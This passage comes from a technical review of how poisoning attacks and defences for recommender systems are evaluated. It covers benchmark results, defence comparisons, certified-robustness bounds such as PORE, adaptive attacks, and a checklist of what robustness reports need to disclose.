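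The results in RecAD show why a test needs a run without an attack. On Yelp data, the target items appeared in the top ten for 1.14% of users with no attack, 0.78% after an attack with random profiles and 0.57% after a segment attack, so both attacks apparently harmed the items they were meant to promote. Wang and colleagues classify both as white-box attacks, yet two grey-box attacks with access to 20% of the data did much better.

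RecAD's precision scores for detectors also need careful reading, because precision depends on the share of fake accounts in the test. The best supervised detector, BayesDetector, found 91% of the fake users in one attack and wrongly flagged 5.4% of genuine ones. With those error rates, its published precision of 0.915 implies that about 39% of the test accounts were fake. If only 1% were fake, precision would be about 15%, so roughly six out of seven flagged accounts would be genuine. The figures for another detector, PCASelectUser, imply that about 5% of its test accounts were fake, so the two precision scores are not comparable.

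In ShillingREC's experiments, the measured effect of an attack depended heavily on the metric. The fake accounts equalled 20% of the training users. On MovieLens-100k, the AUSH attack raised the average rating error of the neural model NeuMF only from 0.754 to 0.762. In the test with clicks, the same attack raised the targets' exposure in NeuMF's top-50 lists from zero to 43%. The targets were popular items in the first case and random ones in the second, but rating error is clearly a poor measure of promotion. The measured effect also depended on list length. With LightGCN, AUSH got its targets into the top 50 for 51% of users but into the top ten for only 0.3%.

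### Defences compared in one experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared defences on the news dataset MIND, using a bandwagon attack. Stability in the table is the share of users whose top-ranked item after the attack was in their top 50 before it.

| Model and defence | Clean NDCG@20 | Change in targets' NDCG@20 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.69 | 0.055 | 71% |
| + GraphRfi (detection) | 0.67 | 0.050 | 61% |
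| + LLM4Dec (detection) | 0.68 | 0.025 | 65% |
| + APT (adversarial training) | 0.65 | 0.046 | 67% |
| + APR (adversarial training) | 0.70 | 0.026 | 90% |
| + PamaCF (adversarial training) | 0.71 | 0.006 | 96% |
| SASRec | 6.50 | 0.083 | 61% |
| + GraphRfi (detection) | 6.35 | 0.067 | 70% |
| + LLM4Dec (detection) | 6.39 | 0.060 | 81% |
| + LoRec (detection) | 6.52 | 0.003 | 76% |
| + APR (adversarial training) | 6.14 | 0.088 | 70% |
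| + ADVTrain (adversarial training) | 6.33 | 0.104 | 71% |

PamaCF worked best for matrix factorization and LoRec for SASRec. APR halved the promotion for matrix factorization but slightly increased it for SASRec, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

The matrix-factorization results are seriously limited because the table ranks defences for a poorly trained model. In a separate test with natural noise, the same kind of model had a clean NDCG@20 of 4.57, more than six times the value in the table. Zhang and colleagues explain that they limited training in the attack test because the targets' scores otherwise became too low to compare the defences. A fully trained model might therefore hardly need defences against this attack.

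In the noise test, 10% random misclicks lowered NDCG@20 from 4.57 to 3.55 for matrix factorization and from 6.50 to 5.46 for SASRec. PLD, the best defence for matrix factorization, makes training more likely to use clicks that appear genuine. It raised the scores under noise to 4.76 for matrix factorization and 6.08 for SASRec.

### How the setup changes the result

The LightGCN experiment on MovieLens-1M also shows how much the choice of target items matters. It uses the RevAdv attack with SharpAP and has 6,014 genuine users and 60 fake ones.

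| Target items | Exposure before | Exposure after | Additional users | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.17% | 6.42% | 135 | 54% |
| Most popular 20% | 8.13% | 13.26% | 309 | 63% |
| Other 80% | 0.46% | 0.88% | 25 | 91% |

The attack in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* gained fewer additional users for unpopular items, but helped those items most in relative terms. The paper's conclusion that unpopular items are harder to promote therefore holds only in absolute terms.

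The budget is equally ambiguous, because it can be counted in accounts or in interactions. Sixty accounts with 38 interactions each add 2,280 interactions, about 1% of the data. The paper also tests limits of up to four times as many interactions per account, which allow up to 9,120 interactions, or 4% of the data, from the same 60 accounts. Fifteen accounts with 152 interactions each would also add 2,280. The difference matters for a certificate like PORE's, which counts accounts. At its default settings, it can cover at most 27 accounts on MovieLens-1M, so it could cover the 15 accounts but not the 60.

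Testers must also choose whether the attacker knows about the defence. The attacks in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* by default use an undefended matrix-factorization model to design their fake users. The defence PamaCF reduced the share of LightGCN users with a target item in their top ten recommendations from 1.86% to 1.67% under RevAdv, and from 2.59% to 2.16% when the attacker added the newer SharpAP method. LightGCN therefore did worse with PamaCF against the combined attack than it did undefended against RevAdv alone, even though the combined attack was not designed to defeat PamaCF.

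An adaptive test would also apply PamaCF to the surrogate, so that the attacker optimises the fake users against the defence. If the defence is a detector, the attacker would also penalise profiles that the detector flags. Without such a test, a low success rate may only mean that the attack was optimised for a different system. Papers often introduce new attacks without studying defences. For example, *AlignPoison* (2026), which attacks recommenders that generate recommendations much as a language model generates text, leaves a systematic study of defences out of scope.

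The PamaCF figures are also a partial independent check on that method. Across twelve combinations of model and attack, PamaCF reduced the target items' exposure by 3% to 19%, far less than in most of the tests in its original paper. But those tests targeted unpopular items with almost no exposure before the attack. The random targets used here already had some exposure, which a defence against fake users is not meant to remove. The comparison with defences does not give the exposure without an attack, so one cannot calculate how much of the attack's gain PamaCF prevented.

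### Reading a certified curve beside an attack curve

For each number of fake users, a certified curve shows a level of accuracy that no attack can push the system below. An attack curve shows the accuracy under attacks that someone has tried. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two curves.

Suppose a system has a precision of 0.203 without an attack. With five fake users, its certified precision, the level it provably cannot fall below, is 0.038, and the strongest known attack lowers its actual precision to 0.18. The worst possible loss is then at least 0.023, which that attack achieved, and at most 0.165, the largest loss consistent with the proof.

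A wide gap between the proven bound and the attack results may come from a loose proof or a weak attack. In the earlier factorization-machine example, which is small enough to check every possible attack, the loose proof accounted for the whole gap. Attack strength can also make a large difference. Adding SharpAP to the RevAdv attack tripled the gain in exposure for random targets against the same recommender, from 0.74 to 2.25 percentage points.

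In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the attack's success first rises and then falls as the limit on interactions per fake user increases. The paper suggests that too many interactions add noise. But the attacker doesn't have to use the full limit, so the strongest possible attack can't get weaker as the limit rises. A falling curve therefore means that the method has missed a better attack. One can correct for this by plotting, at each limit, the best result found at that limit or any lower one.

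The certified and attack curves can be compared only if they describe the same system, measure and budget. An attack on a single recommender can't be used to measure the gap for PORE's ensemble. PORE certifies how many liked items stay in a recommendation list, whereas most attack papers measure the exposure of a target item. The budgets often don't overlap either, since attack tests commonly start at 1% fake users, which is more than PORE can certify against on MovieLens-1M.

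Even a matched comparison leaves some gap between the attack curve and the certified curve if the certificate assumes a separate worst attack for each user. If the attack curve falls below the certified curve, the proof or the code almost certainly contains an error. Testing certified systems with attacks is therefore worthwhile even when the proof looks sound.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

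Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They write mainly about classifiers whose inputs an attacker edits, but most of their objections also apply to recommenders.

A certificate cannot show whether the input is clean. An adversarial example can have a certificate too, which then guarantees that the wrong label is stable. Similarly, a platform that computes its certificates after an attack may guarantee film X's place in Maya's list. PORE's theorem avoids this only by assuming a clean rating matrix. The guarantees against removals discussed earlier can start from contaminated data, but the platform still has to know an upper limit on the number of fake accounts.

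Cullen and colleagues also say that a certificate only measures how far an input is from a change in the output, while an ordinary defence makes attacks harder. This describes a factorization-machine certificate for an existing model well, but it fits PORE and Evidence-First Ranking less well because they limit the attacker's influence by changing how the recommender works. Attacking PORE's ensemble and a single recommender with the same fake users would show how much the voting helps.

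Certificates may help attackers, since they reveal where an attack cannot succeed. A list of every user's certified r would show which users have the least protection. UBA, one of the attacks in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, already distributes fake accounts according to how hard different users are to influence. Knowing each user's r could help only an attacker who exceeds the certified budget, because PORE's proof holds within that budget whatever the attacker knows. To limit this risk, a platform should publish averages and keep individual values private. Cullen and colleagues likewise recommend limiting access to certificates.

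Another objection is that attackers can choose changes that the certificate measures poorly. For a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against changing every pixel value by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Recommender certificates are less open to this objection because counting accounts covers every possible set of ratings that those accounts could enter. But PORE's certificate does not cover hijacked genuine accounts or rewritten item descriptions, which some attackers could use instead of creating fake users.

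Cullen and colleagues say that a certified radius means little without context and that researchers seldom compare the resources different methods require. They suggest the neural-network verification competition as an example to follow. An account budget is easier to interpret than a radius, but recommender research also has few such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues left the factorization-machine certificate out of their experiment because it works for only one type of model.

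They also want open code and careful proof checking, and point to OpenDP, a shared library for differential privacy, as an example. Errors in several recommender theorems discussed earlier support this advice.

Their broadest worry is that the word "certified" makes people complacent. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect users to overestimate how much they are getting. Describing certificates precisely largely solves this problem. Few people would mistake "no ten new accounts can replace more than two of these five films" for a claim that the whole system is secure.

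With PORE, a positive certified r rules out specific attacks, but an r of zero may only mean that the proof is loose or that the user received few votes. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for recommenders, when they suggest that only the absence of a certificate is reliably informative.

### What a report has to disclose

A reader needs the following information to check a claim about robustness:

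- The exact data, including filtering and how the authors split them. After filtering, "MovieLens-1M" has 226,310 interactions in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* and 567,533 in RecAD.
- What the attacker knows about the data, the model and the defence. "Grey-box" is too vague, since Cheng and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the algorithm but not its parameters, and Wang and colleagues for one who has part of the data but does not know the model.
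- The number of fake accounts, the limit on interactions per account and the total number of fake interactions.
- The number of target items, how the authors chose them and how popular they were.
- How long the model trained, and whether the authors tuned its settings on clean or poisoned data.
- Accuracy and target exposure with and without the attack, each with and without the defence. Summary scores are not enough. If an attack raises exposure from 4% to 10% and a defence lowers it to 6%, a score called RI is 67% by the formula in Cheng and colleagues' survey and 50% by the one in Zhang and colleagues'.
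- The number of runs, what differed between them, and the spread of the change within each run.
- Which adaptive attacks the authors tried and how much computation they used.
- For a certificate, the full theorem with its assumptions, the reference set, the probability of error and the share of users with no guarantee.
- The code, the fake profiles and the resulting lists. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the clean exposure for one model on MovieLens-1M is 1.52% in one table and 2.42% in another, and only the original files could show why.
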